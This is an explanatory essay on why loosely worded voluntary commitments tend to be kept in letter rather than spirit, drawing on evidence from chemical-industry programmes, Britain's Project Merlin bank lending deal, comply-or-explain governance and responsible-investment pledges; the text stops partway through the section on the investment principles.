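# Why vaguely worded voluntary commitments tend to be met in letter rather than spirit: evidence from finance, chemicals and social media

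## What does it mean to keep the letter of a promise but not its spirit?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law required the promiser to make. Companies and whole industries often make them when the public or a government presses them to behave better. American chemical manufacturers did so under Responsible Care, a programme that their trade association started in 1989 and that called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or designing a more efficient production process, but that a hypothetical company could also meet it by using less paper in its offices.

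The letter of a commitment is what its words require when read most literally. Its spirit is the purpose the public was told it would serve. A chemical company that saves office paper while releasing as much toxic waste as before has kept the letter of its promise but done almost nothing to fulfil its spirit. Such literal compliance need not be dishonest. King and Lenox group together firms that adopt the outward form of a standard without changing their behaviour, whether through deception or naivety.

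Responsible Care is also an example of self-regulation, in which an industry writes, and usually polices, the rules for its own members. Other voluntary commitments involve the state. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) distinguishes industry programmes from those whose terms a government sets before inviting firms to join, and from agreements that firms negotiate with governments. Who writes the terms affects how demanding they are likely to be. Nash observed in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a trade association depends on its members' fees, and that members who dislike the pressure can leave. She found that the associations let members meet their codes in their own way and at their own pace.

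Commitments also differ in what they promise. An input commitment is a promise to have a process, policy or post in place, whatever the result. An outcome commitment is a promise to reach a stated result, such as a fall in emissions by a set date. The Responsible Care codes contained more than 100 management practices but no required level of emissions, so they were input commitments. A company can keep an input commitment in full and still pollute as much as before. It can also use the new process to make large changes, so the type of promise alone does not determine compliance.

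### Four things that can happen to a pledge

A company that has made a pledge may keep it in substance, keep it only literally, break it outright, or rewrite it before it binds. Corporate climate targets due in 2020 give a rough idea of how often some of these happen. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) traced 1,041 firms with such targets. They found that 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) missed them, and 320 (31%) had disclosed no outcome by 2021. The researchers classed the targets in this last group as "disappeared".

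A company can stop mentioning a target and set new ones. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the Finnish airline Finnair announced in 2017 that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention that target, and the airline had set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

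Jiang and colleagues thought that some of the firms whose targets had disappeared had silently dropped them, while others had replaced them with more ambitious ones. Where these firms had promised an absolute cut, the researchers could work out the result from published emissions, and 63% would have missed their targets. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

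Companies also revise targets openly but inconspicuously. Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, found that the oil company Shell had changed its 2030 goal for cutting carbon intensity from 20% to 15–20%, so a 15% cut now meets it. Shell had also dropped its goal of a 45% cut by 2035. It disclosed both changes in small print on page 49 of a report.

A company can set a numerical target so low that its existing course will reach it, so counting the firms that met their targets does not separate substantive from literal compliance. In 1995 German industry associations promised to cut fuel consumption by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005, and by 2000 they had fulfilled most of their commitments. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* reports that in cement, the one industry with enough historical data for a comparison, fuel efficiency improved at about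 the same yearly rate under the pledge as it had over the previous two decades. The pledge seems to have changed very little, even though it committed the cement makers to an outcome.

The same words can also lead to different results in different firms. Nash describes a 1995 study of 16 mid-sized companies that had adopted Responsible Care. Some, which the researchers called "drifters", did little more than document their existing practices. Others put significant resources into the programme, and their senior managers were actively involved. All of them could say they were taking part in the programme.

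### How an outsider can tell the difference

To judge whether a company has kept the spirit of its pledge, an outsider needs to know the purpose stated at signing, the measured result, and what would have happened without the pledge.

The stated purpose matters because companies usually have several motives. The chemical association said that Responsible Care existed to improve members' environmental and safety performance and thereby public opinion of the industry. Better public opinion helped the members, but they offered the public better performance, so performance is the thing to measure.

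Often nobody has measured whether a commitment achieved its purpose. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements. In 118 of them, firms had no duty to report the results of their monitoring, and in 47 they had no duty to monitor at all. Evaluators then rely on what they can see, such as management systems or better relations between business and government. For example, auditors of the Canadian version of Responsible Care checked whether a plant had every part of the required management system but did not assess the plant's environmental performance.

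Even a direct measure can mislead if it captures the wrong thing. Canadian plants reported a 30% fall in the weight of their on-site toxic releases between 1993 and 1998. When Harrison and a colleague adjusted the figures for how poisonous each substance was, the fall became a 9% rise.

The comparison is the hardest part. Harrison describes three baselines. The simplest is a past year. A more demanding one is what firms would have done anyway ("business as usual"). The most demanding is what a different policy, such as regulation, would have achieved. This last baseline is the relevant one when an industry has offered a promise in place of a law.

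Harrison's account of the 33/50 programme shows how much the choice matters. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their discharges of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by the end of 1992 and by 50% by the end of 1995. To join, a firm only had to write to the agency and pledge some reduction. Discharges had fallen 55% by 1995, and many, including the EPA, cited the programme as a success. She narrowed that figure step by step.

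| What the figure counts | Reduction by 1995 |
|---|---|
| All firms, compared with 1988 | 55% |
| All firms, compared with 1990, the year before the launch | 47% |
| Participating firms' cuts only, as a share of all 1990 discharges | 32% |
| Participants' cuts beyond the rate of non-participants, as a share of all 1990 discharges | 11% |

The EPA used 1988 as its starting point because that was the latest year with data, so the headline figure included more than two years of reductions from before the programme existed. From 1990 to 1995, participants cut their discharges by 55%, but firms that never joined also cut theirs by 36%, a gap of 19 percentage points. Participants accounted for a little under three fifths of total discharges in 1990, so the gap comes to about 11% of that total.

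Harrison considers even 11% too high. Two of the 17 chemicals fell under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer, and made up 27% of the reductions after 1990. Resources mentions a later study that left out those two chemicals and found that participation led to higher emissions.

### Why signatories are hard to compare with everyone else

The last row of the table assumes that, without the programme, participants would have behaved like non-participants. That is doubtful because firms choose whether to sign. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih note in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* that, without a randomised experiment, the decision to take part may be correlated with the outcome being evaluated.

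A simple comparison of signatories with other firms overstates a pledge's effect if the firms that sign already planned to improve, and hides a real effect if they would otherwise have done less than their competitors. Both kinds of signatory exist. King and Lenox found that chemical companies with high emissions for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) found that firms with stronger climate management were more likely to pledge to reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by around mid-century.

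To deal with the problem, Dietz and Hastreiter first matched firms that had made the pledge with firms that had not but had looked similar beforehand. They then compared how each group changed over time, a method known as difference-in-differences. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any gap that opens after signing is the effect of the pledge. Matching can only account for recorded characteristics, so a firm's private plans may still distort the result.

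Dietz and Hastreiter found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Most of their estimates pointed towards lower emissions but were imprecise. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve, often starting shortly before the firm announced its pledge. The firms may have been preparing to make the promise, or they may have promised what they were already doing. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the pledges are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". They add that a firm may have a sound reason to wait, such as expecting low-carbon technology to become cheaper, so a lack of early change does not prove that it never meant to act.

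Other evaluations have tended to find small effects. The energy and climate programmes that Resources reviewed reduced emissions or energy use by less than 10%, typically by about 5%. Coglianese and Nash report that when studies detect an effect on firms, it is usually small.

### Why governments and companies use voluntary commitments

Governments have practical reasons to accept promises in place of laws. Coglianese and Nash note that an agency can often set up a voluntary programme by administrative action, without waiting for a legislature. Managers know better than officials where their plants could cut pollution cheaply, and a flexible promise lets them use that knowledge. A uniform rule may impose costs on firms where it does little good. Voluntary programmes still cost public money. The EPA spent about $352 million on its voluntary programmes in 2006.

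Voluntary commitments give companies flexibility and public recognition, but many companies mainly want to avoid regulation. Harrison cites a European Commission survey in which about two thirds of industry respondents said the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements was the chance to avoid or postpone regulation.

Starting with promises makes more sense when nobody yet knows what a good rule would look like. Wildeford made this argument about artificial intelligence in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (February 2025). He pointed to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them. He also acknowledged that companies able to adapt their promises can withdraw them too. Google said in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, but removed that commitment in 2025.

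### Loose wording and two rival explanations

Flexibility usually comes from loose wording, such as a promise of "ongoing reduction" with no figure. The claim at issue is that loose wording leads to literal compliance, because companies will take an easy way of keeping a promise if the words allow it.

One rival explanation is that companies do little because they gain from making a promise and lose nothing by neglecting it, however precise the wording. The 2020 climate targets offer some support for this, since nearly a third disappeared even though they had numbers and a deadline. Jiang and colleagues found that media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after firms announced targets, but they found no significant penalty from investors, the media or rating agencies when firms missed them.

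The other rival explanation is that companies do little because no independent party checks on them. Only three of the 88 firms that missed their targets received media coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure themselves. Firms that attracted more coverage on greenhouse gases were more likely to meet their targets, although they may have differed in other ways too. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King put sanctions first and impartial evaluation second among the conditions for effective self-regulation, and did not list precise wording.

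These explanations overlap, since an inspector can hardly find a violation of a promise that specifies nothing, but they lead to different predictions. If wording is the main cause, replacing a loose standard with an exact rule should change conduct even when incentives and checks stay the same. If incentives are the main cause, companies will meet the exact rule in the cheapest way available, or drop it. If missing checks are the main cause, the same loose promise should produce better results once inspectors the company doesn't control start checking.

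## Did chemical companies that promised to pollute less do so?

American chemical companies have taken part in three large voluntary programmes to cut pollution, each with more exact targets than the last. Members of Responsible Care promised continual improvement without setting a numerical target. In the 33/50 programme, the EPA set a numerical goal for the whole country and let each company choose its own contribution. In the PFOA Stewardship Program, which began in 2006, every company accepted the same percentage cut. If loose wording is the main reason companies do little, the results should improve from one programme to the next.

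### How Responsible Care worked

The trade association created Responsible Care after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to figures cited by King and Lenox. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one plant damaged the reputation of all the companies. The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

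Its six codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and customers' use of products. Members had to carry out certain tasks and employ certain specialists, but chose their own targets. Under the distribution code, for example, they had to take measures "appropriate to the risk level". Nash notes that each company decided for itself what was appropriate.

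The association checked very little. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Members had no deadline for adopting the practices until 1996, when the association's board set one for the end of 1999. Before then, only a consultant who compiled the results knew how individual members were doing. From 1994 a company could ask a team of industry managers and outsiders to review its management systems, but the team checked only that the systems existed. For instance, it would confirm that a company had a written plan for transport accidents without judging whether the plan worked. About half the members had gone through a review by July 2000, and they did not have to show anyone the results.

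The association's policy was to remove companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it said it had never expelled one. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". However, Nash mentions reports that some firms resigned under pressure.

### What happened to members' emissions

King and Lenox measured the programme's effect using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which US plants must report their releases of listed chemicals each year. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

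The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They predicted every plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. A falling score meant the firm was becoming cleaner relative to others in the same business.

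From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year when King and Lenox compared firms and 0.021 points when they compared plants, both statistically significant. The effect was small, since the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes was about 0.4 points, roughly nine times the firm-level gap.

Members may have differed from other firms in ways that the data did not capture. King and Lenox therefore also ran a fixed-effects model, which removes differences between firms that stay the same over time. The estimates were still negative, at 0.070 points for firms and 0.009 for plants, but neither was statistically significant. This model can detect an effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but were more confident that it had not made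 members improve faster.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1989, the annual rate at which non-members cut their toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than 2. The difference was statistically significant in all four versions of this calculation, including those with fixed effects, which makes it stronger evidence than the first comparison. Even so, the difference might have arisen because members had used up their cheapest options earlier or, as King and Lenox suggested, because the programme turned critics' attention towards non-members.

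The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The association could therefore cite real reductions, even though its members were improving hardly any faster than before the promise.

### Correcting for which companies joined

Since dirtier firms were more likely to join, members' slow progress might reflect how hard their pollution was to cut rather than the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate these explanations in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They also objected that King and Lenox had relied on companies' own unreliable reports of changes in output. A plant whose output fell by 20% might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

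Gamper-Rabindran and Finger solved this problem with what economists call an instrumental variable, something that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. They used the circumstances of the firm's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it must do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so if pollution there changes, the researchers can attribute the change to membership.

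About a quarter of the plants belonged to firms with no other plants. To include these plants, the researchers used other predictors of membership, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

A draft of the study, covering 1,523 firms and 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that members' plants did not reduce their pollution per employee relative to comparable plants. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher. The final estimate, from 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms, was that membership raised a plant's total toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to about four years of cuts.

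These results depend on the assumption that what happens at one plant does not affect pollution at another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the increase there to Responsible Care. The researchers tested their instruments statistically, but such tests cannot rule out every link between plants. The estimated size of the effect also changed considerably between the draft and the final version. Neither these researchers nor King and Lenox found that membership reduced pollution on average, and that finding is more secure.

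Canada's version of the programme had stronger checks, with external verification from 1994. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, report that members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while increasing output. They credit the programme with spreading the cuts across all members, but also attribute the cuts to compulsory reporting, a government programme on toxic substances and legal limits on some chemicals. They had no comparison group that could separate these influences.

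### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution did not

Responsible Care members also promised to operate more safely, and the evidence on that promise is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

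The larger figure is fragile. It is based on only 304 accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by the same researchers, shows that members' plants had a higher accident rate than other plants, 1.59% a year against 1.12%. The reduction appears only after they adjust for the kinds of firms that joined, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%.

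Their model also implied, impossibly, that without the programme members' plants would have had a 4.3% yearly chance of an accident of any kind but a 6.7% chance of an accident involving process safety or a breach of rules related to the codes. The estimated size of the effect is therefore less credible than its direction.

The same companies promised to reduce both accidents and pollution, under similarly loose codes and with the same weak checks, so if accidents did fall, the difference needs explaining. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think that accidents were easier to reduce and that companies gained more from reducing them. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying closer attention, and a chief executive who has to sign a safety report and discuss it with other chief executives is more likely to pay that attention. Workers cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Cutting pollution,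 however, usually requires new equipment or a redesigned process. A company with fewer accidents also saves on insurance and legal claims, but it may gain nothing from reducing a pollutant that no law restricts.

Accidents are also harder to hide than gradual changes in a plant's emissions, which few people notice. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, observed that the public readily connects a chemical disaster with a particular plant and its owner.

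Companies also acted on the codes when the burden fell on other businesses. In the study of 16 mid-sized firms that Nash describes, every company began to demand more from its distributors and set up a system for auditing the carriers that moved its chemicals. A few stopped using distributors that fell short. King and Lenox measured only toxic releases, so their study could not detect these improvements.

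The programme seems to have helped members' reputations as well. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to other firms after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Members could get that protection whether or not they polluted less.

### The 33/50 programme

The 33/50 programme had an exact national target, but companies set their own targets and timetables, so an individual company's promise could be vague. In an early progress report, the EPA counted 236 clear commitments, for cuts averaging 50%, among the first 600 companies it had invited. Many other replies needed clarification before the agency could include them in its totals.

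The EPA's final record of the programme (1999) lists 1,294 participants. They made up 13% of the eligible companies but produced more than 60% of the 1988 discharges. Some had promised to use less of a chemical without saying how much less they would release. Others had tied their goals to production levels or given no number. The agency could compare promises with results for 779 companies, and about three quarters of those met their pledges.

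| Companies | Number | Change in discharges, 1988–1990 | Change in discharges, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met or exceeded their pledge | 593 | −22.0% | −65.3% |
| Missed their pledge | 186 | −14.8% | +1.1% |
| Made a pledge the EPA could not calculate | 515 | −17.4% | −49.1% |
| Did not take part | 8,873 | −7.1% | −35.8% |

Within the programme, companies whose pledged cuts the EPA could calculate reduced their combined discharges by 56% after 1990, and those whose pledged cuts it could not calculate reduced theirs by 49%. This rough comparison shows a modest gap between exact and inexact promises. Because the companies chose how to word their own promises, the gap may reflect the kind of company that was willing to name a figure.

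The 1988 baseline made the pledges easier to keep. Companies that met their pledges had promised to remove 316 million pounds in total, but they had already removed 149 million, almost half, by 1990, before the EPA invited them to make pledges.

The US General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, raised the same problem while the programme was still running. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), about 40% of the reductions reported by 1992 had happened before the programme started, and companies outside it accounted for about 26%. According to a companion GAO report, the EPA replied that it had counted the earlier reductions to recognise companies that had acted early. It also believed that the programme had influenced some companies that never joined. If so, subtracting the progress of non-participants, as Harrison did to reach her figure of 11%, understates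 the programme's effect.

Comparing the 17 targeted chemicals with the others on the register avoids this difficulty. Before the programme, discharges of the targeted chemicals fell by 15% over two years, and those of the others by 14%. Between 1990 and 1995, discharges of the targeted chemicals fell by 47%, or 40% without the two ozone-depleting chemicals, while those of the others fell by 25%. In the following year, discharges of the targeted chemicals fell by another 11%, while those of the others barely changed.

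This is the best evidence that the programme had some effect, but it is not conclusive. Congress had classed the targeted chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies knew that compulsory standards were coming and had good reason to start cutting pollution early.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies. A parent company counted as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, and some plants made their own commitments to the EPA while others did not. Plants that had made a commitment did not cut their discharges more than the others.

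Their comparison cannot show whether the parent companies responded to the programme, since a company could have kept its promise through plants that made no commitment of their own. Researchers also disagree about the plants. Vidovic and Khanna cite a 2009 study by Bi and Khanna that linked participation to a significant fall in emissions, but that study also included plants whose parent companies had never joined. Company-level studies have had mixed results.

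Companies lost little by ignoring a pledge. They could leave the programme without a penalty. The main rewards were public recognition and certificates, and the EPA gave companies their first certificate just for joining. The 186 companies that missed their pledges had promised to cut their discharges by 54 million pounds but cut them by 14 million. All of that reduction came before 1991, and their discharges then rose slightly.

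### What the numbers left out

Companies can meet even an exact target without making the intended change if the target is poorly measured. The EPA wanted companies to prevent pollution at the source, for example by replacing a toxic solvent with a harmless one. But it also accepted reductions from treating or recycling waste, and did not require companies to say which method they had used. The totals excluded waste that companies sent away for recycling or for burning as fuel. A plant could therefore lower its total by sending solvent to a recycler and still use as much as before.

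The companies estimated their own releases, and neither the EPA nor the states had to verify them. In the second of its reports, GAO described a plant in Virginia whose reported releases of methanol fell from 6.1 million to 2.4 million pounds in one year because the plant had changed how it estimated them. In a sample of plants reporting for 1989 and 1990, 24% had changed their method. Methanol was not one of the 17 targeted chemicals, but the 33/50 totals and the data in the studies of Responsible Care came from the same register.

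The PFOA Stewardship Program removed most of the discretion that companies had under 33/50. PFOA is a long-lasting synthetic chemical that was used to make non-stick and stain-resistant materials. In 2006 the EPA asked eight major manufacturers to cut both their PFOA emissions and the amount of PFOA in their products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work towards eliminating it by 2015. The commitment also covered chemicals that can break down into PFOA and similar compounds with longer carbon chains. All eight companies agreed, and all reported meeting the goals.

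Some of the replacements were chemically similar to PFOA. DuPont switched to GenX, which is used for the same purpose in manufacturing and also persists in the environment, but was not on the programme's list. Researchers later found GenX in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, which supplies drinking water downstream of the plant that made it. In 2021 the EPA concluded from animal studies that GenX can damage the liver.

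The EPA had reviewed GenX and allowed its use under certain conditions, so DuPont had not evaded the regulator. The companies did what they had promised about PFOA. Whether they also kept the spirit of the promise depends on whether it was meant to remove one group of chemicals or to protect people from chemicals like them.

### How much the wording explains

The results partly fit the idea that exact wording helps. Companies made the deepest cuts when each had a high numerical target, and researchers found no reduction from Responsible Care, which had no target. But the programmes also differed in size and oversight. The PFOA programme involved eight companies and one family of chemicals, and the companies sent yearly progress reports to a government agency. Responsible Care covered well over a hundred companies and hundreds of chemicals, and was supervised by an association that depended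 on its members. Better monitoring or stronger government pressure could have produced the same pattern.

Comparisons within a single programme suggest that wording matters less. Under Responsible Care, equally loose promises may have reduced accidents but not pollution, which suggests that the companies' incentives mattered. Under 33/50, companies with calculable pledges did only slightly better than those without. King and Lenox emphasised sanctions imposed by well-informed outsiders, citing the nuclear power industry, where a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors.

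None of these programmes shows what Responsible Care members would have done with a numerical target and the same weak checks. Responsible Care and 33/50 also overlapped from 1991 to 1995, and large chemical companies could belong to both, so a cut a company made for one programme would appear in the data for the other.

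## How did banks and investors keep their pledges without changing much?

The chemical programmes with the most exact targets also had the closest supervision, so it is hard to tell which mattered. In 2011 Britain's largest banks made a lending pledge with both a target in pounds and results published by the central bank. They easily beat the main target, yet businesses repaid more to them that year than they borrowed.

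### Project Merlin

Lending to British companies had been shrinking since 2009, after the financial crisis, and small firms in particular complained that they could not borrow. In February 2011 the government announced the outcome of Project Merlin, its talks with the banks. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, RBS and Santander stated a "capacity and willingness" to lend businesses £190 billion during the year, including £76 billion for small and medium-sized firms, according to the UK government's *Government welcomes banks' statements on lending 15% more to SMEs*. All but Santander also promised to pay less in bonuses than the year before. Among other things, the government promised not to repeat a one-off tax on bonuses in 2011.

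The arrangement put more pressure on the banks than most voluntary commitments do. The Bank of England would publish the lending figures every quarter, and each chief executive's pay would depend partly on lending to small firms. George Osborne, the finance minister, told Parliament that the government could take further measures if the banks fell short (Hansard, 2011). His opposition counterpart, Ed Balls, said that financial experts considered the deal "vague, toothless and unenforceable".

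One weakness was that the figure counted gross lending, which is all the new credit a bank provides in a period, rather than net lending, which subtracts what borrowers repay. Suppose a bank lends small firms £20 million in a year and they repay £28 million, so their total debt to the bank falls by £8 million. The next year the bank raises its gross lending by 15%, to £23 million, which would satisfy a target like Merlin's. But it also calls in old loans faster, and repayments rise to £33 million. The firms' debt now falls by £10 million, more than it did before the bank made its promise.

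Vince Cable, the business secretary at the time of the deal, had warned of this problem less than a year earlier. Weldon's *Banks let off the hook on lending* quotes him as saying that banks could meet a gross target "while withdrawing capital from small to medium-sized businesses". The coalition government had also said in its founding agreement that it would consider net targets for the nationalised banks. When a member of Parliament asked Osborne whether the target he had negotiated was gross or net, he replied that it was gross, like the targets the previous government had agreed with those banks.

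The other weakness was a discretion clause, which lets the promiser decide whether or how far a promise applies. Each bank's lending was "subject to its normal commercial objectives", its credit standards and the availability of funding. Osborne told Parliament that the banks "commit to lend £76 billion". But City A.M.'s *Banks' lending agreements* explained that the Merlin figure was "not technically a target", because the banks had only agreed to have the money ready if businesses asked for it on terms the banks found acceptable.

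The Bank of England published the full-year results in February 2012.

| Gross lending | 2010 | Stated for 2011 | Result for 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | £179bn | £190bn | £214.9bn |
| Small and medium-sized firms | £66bn | £76bn | £74.9bn |

Under Project Merlin, the banks beat their overall lending target by £24.9 billion and missed their target for small firms by £1.1 billion. After repayments, however, lending fell by £9.6 billion over the year, according to Central Banking's *UK banks miss 'Project Merlin' lending targets*. Grierson (2012) reported in *Bank lending falls despite 'Project Merlin' agreement* that it fell in every quarter. Other estimates of the fall, calculated differently, range from £6.6 billion to £10.7 billion.

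The banks kept the letter of their overall promise, which covered gross lending, while businesses' total borrowing from them fell. They narrowly missed the small-firm figure, although gross lending to these firms still rose by 13%. Four of the five banks said they had beaten their own small-firm targets, so the shortfall came from RBS, which taxpayers mostly owned. RBS could still cite the discretion clause and deny that it had broken its word.

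The gross figures made the banks' lending look larger, because they counted credit that businesses could draw on as well as money they had borrowed. The Independent compared the £157.4 billion "made available" in the first three quarters of 2011 with the £77.3 billion that businesses actually borrowed. The two figures come from separate data, so the gap is only a rough guide. The Bank of England's *Publication date of 2011 Q4 Project Merlin* warned that definitions varied between lenders and that it had not collected the Merlin data under its usual statistical code. Michael Saunders, an economist at Citigroup, told City A.M. that the figures bore "no relation to the cost and availability of credit".

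#### The banks' defence

The banks said few businesses wanted to borrow. Their trade association pointed to Bank of England data showing that small firms' demand for credit had fallen in three of the previous four quarters. The Bank of England's *Trends in Lending* (2012) gives this some support, since most major lenders reported muted demand from small and medium-sized firms. But small businesses often told the Bank's regional staff that credit was still hard to get. The Spectator's *Project Merlin may not wield a magic wand* added that some firms had not applied because they expected a refusal.

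Both accounts can be true. A bank's prices, terms and reputation for refusing loans affect how much credit firms ask for, so weak demand may partly result from the bank's own conduct. The banks had promised only to be willing to lend, so nobody could tell from the totals whether they had kept their promise.

Lending might also have fallen further without the deal. Osborne said that the banks had been expecting to lend less in 2011. According to the Bank of England, net lending to companies by all UK lenders fell by an average of £2.1 billion a month in 2010 but by only £0.4 billion a month in the third quarter of 2011. Merlin may have contributed to this improvement, or the contraction may have been easing anyway. The longer trend was worse for smaller firms. The National Audit Office's *Improving access to finance for small and medium-sized enterprises* (2013) cites research showing that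 new fixed-term bank loans to them fell by 23% between 2009 and 2012.

Cable had warned of further action when lending to small firms fell about £2 billion behind schedule in the first quarter. After the full-year results, a Treasury minister called the figures "good news", and the government turned to subsidies instead of renewing the deal. Under the National Loan Guarantee Scheme, which began in March 2012, the government guaranteed banks' own borrowing to make it cheaper, and participating banks had to pass on the whole saving to businesses, according to a University of Birmingham briefing.

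### Comply or explain

Britain's code on how companies should run their boards gives them even more freedom than Merlin gave the banks. A listed company can depart from any provision but must explain why, so the code is not purely voluntary. This approach is called "comply or explain". Supporters argued that this flexibility would encourage companies to adopt the spirit of the code, whereas a law would lead them to tick boxes.

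For *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005) read the annual reports of 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 to see how they used this freedom. They checked eight provisions of the version of the code then in force, including separating the jobs of chairman and chief executive, setting up an audit committee, and limiting directors' notice periods to one year.

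Many companies did change their arrangements. Average compliance with a provision rose from 77% to 91% over the period. The share of companies with directors' contracts of a year or less rose from 35% to 80%, and the share with a senior independent director, to whom shareholders could take concerns, rose from 57% to 92%. These were the two largest increases, and both provisions were either new or stricter than in the previous code. That timing suggests the code had some influence, although there were no similar companies outside it to compare with.

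The explanations were much worse. Arcot and colleagues sorted them by whether they contained specific, checkable facts about the company. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline passed this test in 2002 by saying it gave directors longer contracts partly to protect its intellectual property. Rentokil Initial, a services company, failed it in 1998 by saying only that its longer contracts were "in the best interests of the company". The test was lenient because the researchers did not judge whether a reason was good.

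When companies did not comply, they gave no explanation in 17% of cases. In Arcot and colleagues' summary of the typical pattern for a provision, companies comply in about 90 out of 100 cases, give no explanation in two, an unconvincing one in six and a genuine one in two. A company that gives no explanation breaks even the letter of the code. The six unconvincing explanations satisfy the letter, because the code required an explanation without specifying what it had to contain.

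The code relied on shareholders to reject bad explanations, and they rarely did. Companies usually repeated the same explanation each year until they switched to full compliance. Companies that had complied and then stopped mostly gave no reason. Morrison, a supermarket chain, ignored six of the eight provisions for years and had no non-executive directors. Shareholders apparently raised no objection while the company did well. Morrison issued its first profit warning in July 2004, and under pressure from shareholders it appointed its first non-executive director the following March.

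Investors may have lost money by paying so little attention. Arcot and colleagues compared companies that complied or gave specific reasons for not complying with companies that did neither. Shares in the first group returned 5% a year more, and over 12% more after adjusting for company size and valuation. The 12% figure is probably too high, because the adjustment didn't account for the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. Compliance alone was not associated with significantly better returns. The explanations, which most shareholders ignored, seem to have been the informative part of the code.

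In December 2011 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees the code, brought companies and large investors together to try to settle what counted as a proper explanation. *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (FRC, 2012) says the FRC hoped the result would help it argue in Brussels against new prescriptive rules, so the prospect of legislation gave it a reason to act. In 2014 the FRC found that 94% of companies met all, or all but one or two, of the code's provisions. *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'* (Hinks, 2015) reports that the FRC's chairman still thought the explanations needed closer scrutiny.

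Arcot and colleagues suggested making some provisions compulsory. For example, almost every company already had enough independent directors, so a legal rule would have placed little burden on companies. Those that fell short were more likely to say nothing than to give a specific reason. The researchers saw more value in keeping the provision on senior independent directors flexible, since over 40% of the explanations there were specific.

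### The Principles for Responsible Investment

Large investors launched the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI) in 2006 with the backing of the United Nations. Signatories commit to incorporating environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into their investment analysis and decisions. By the end of 2021 they managed over $120 trillion. The pledge is an input commitment, meaning that it covers how investors make decisions but not what they end up owning. A fund manager who reads a report on an oil company's emissions and then buys the shares anyway can say they kept the promise.

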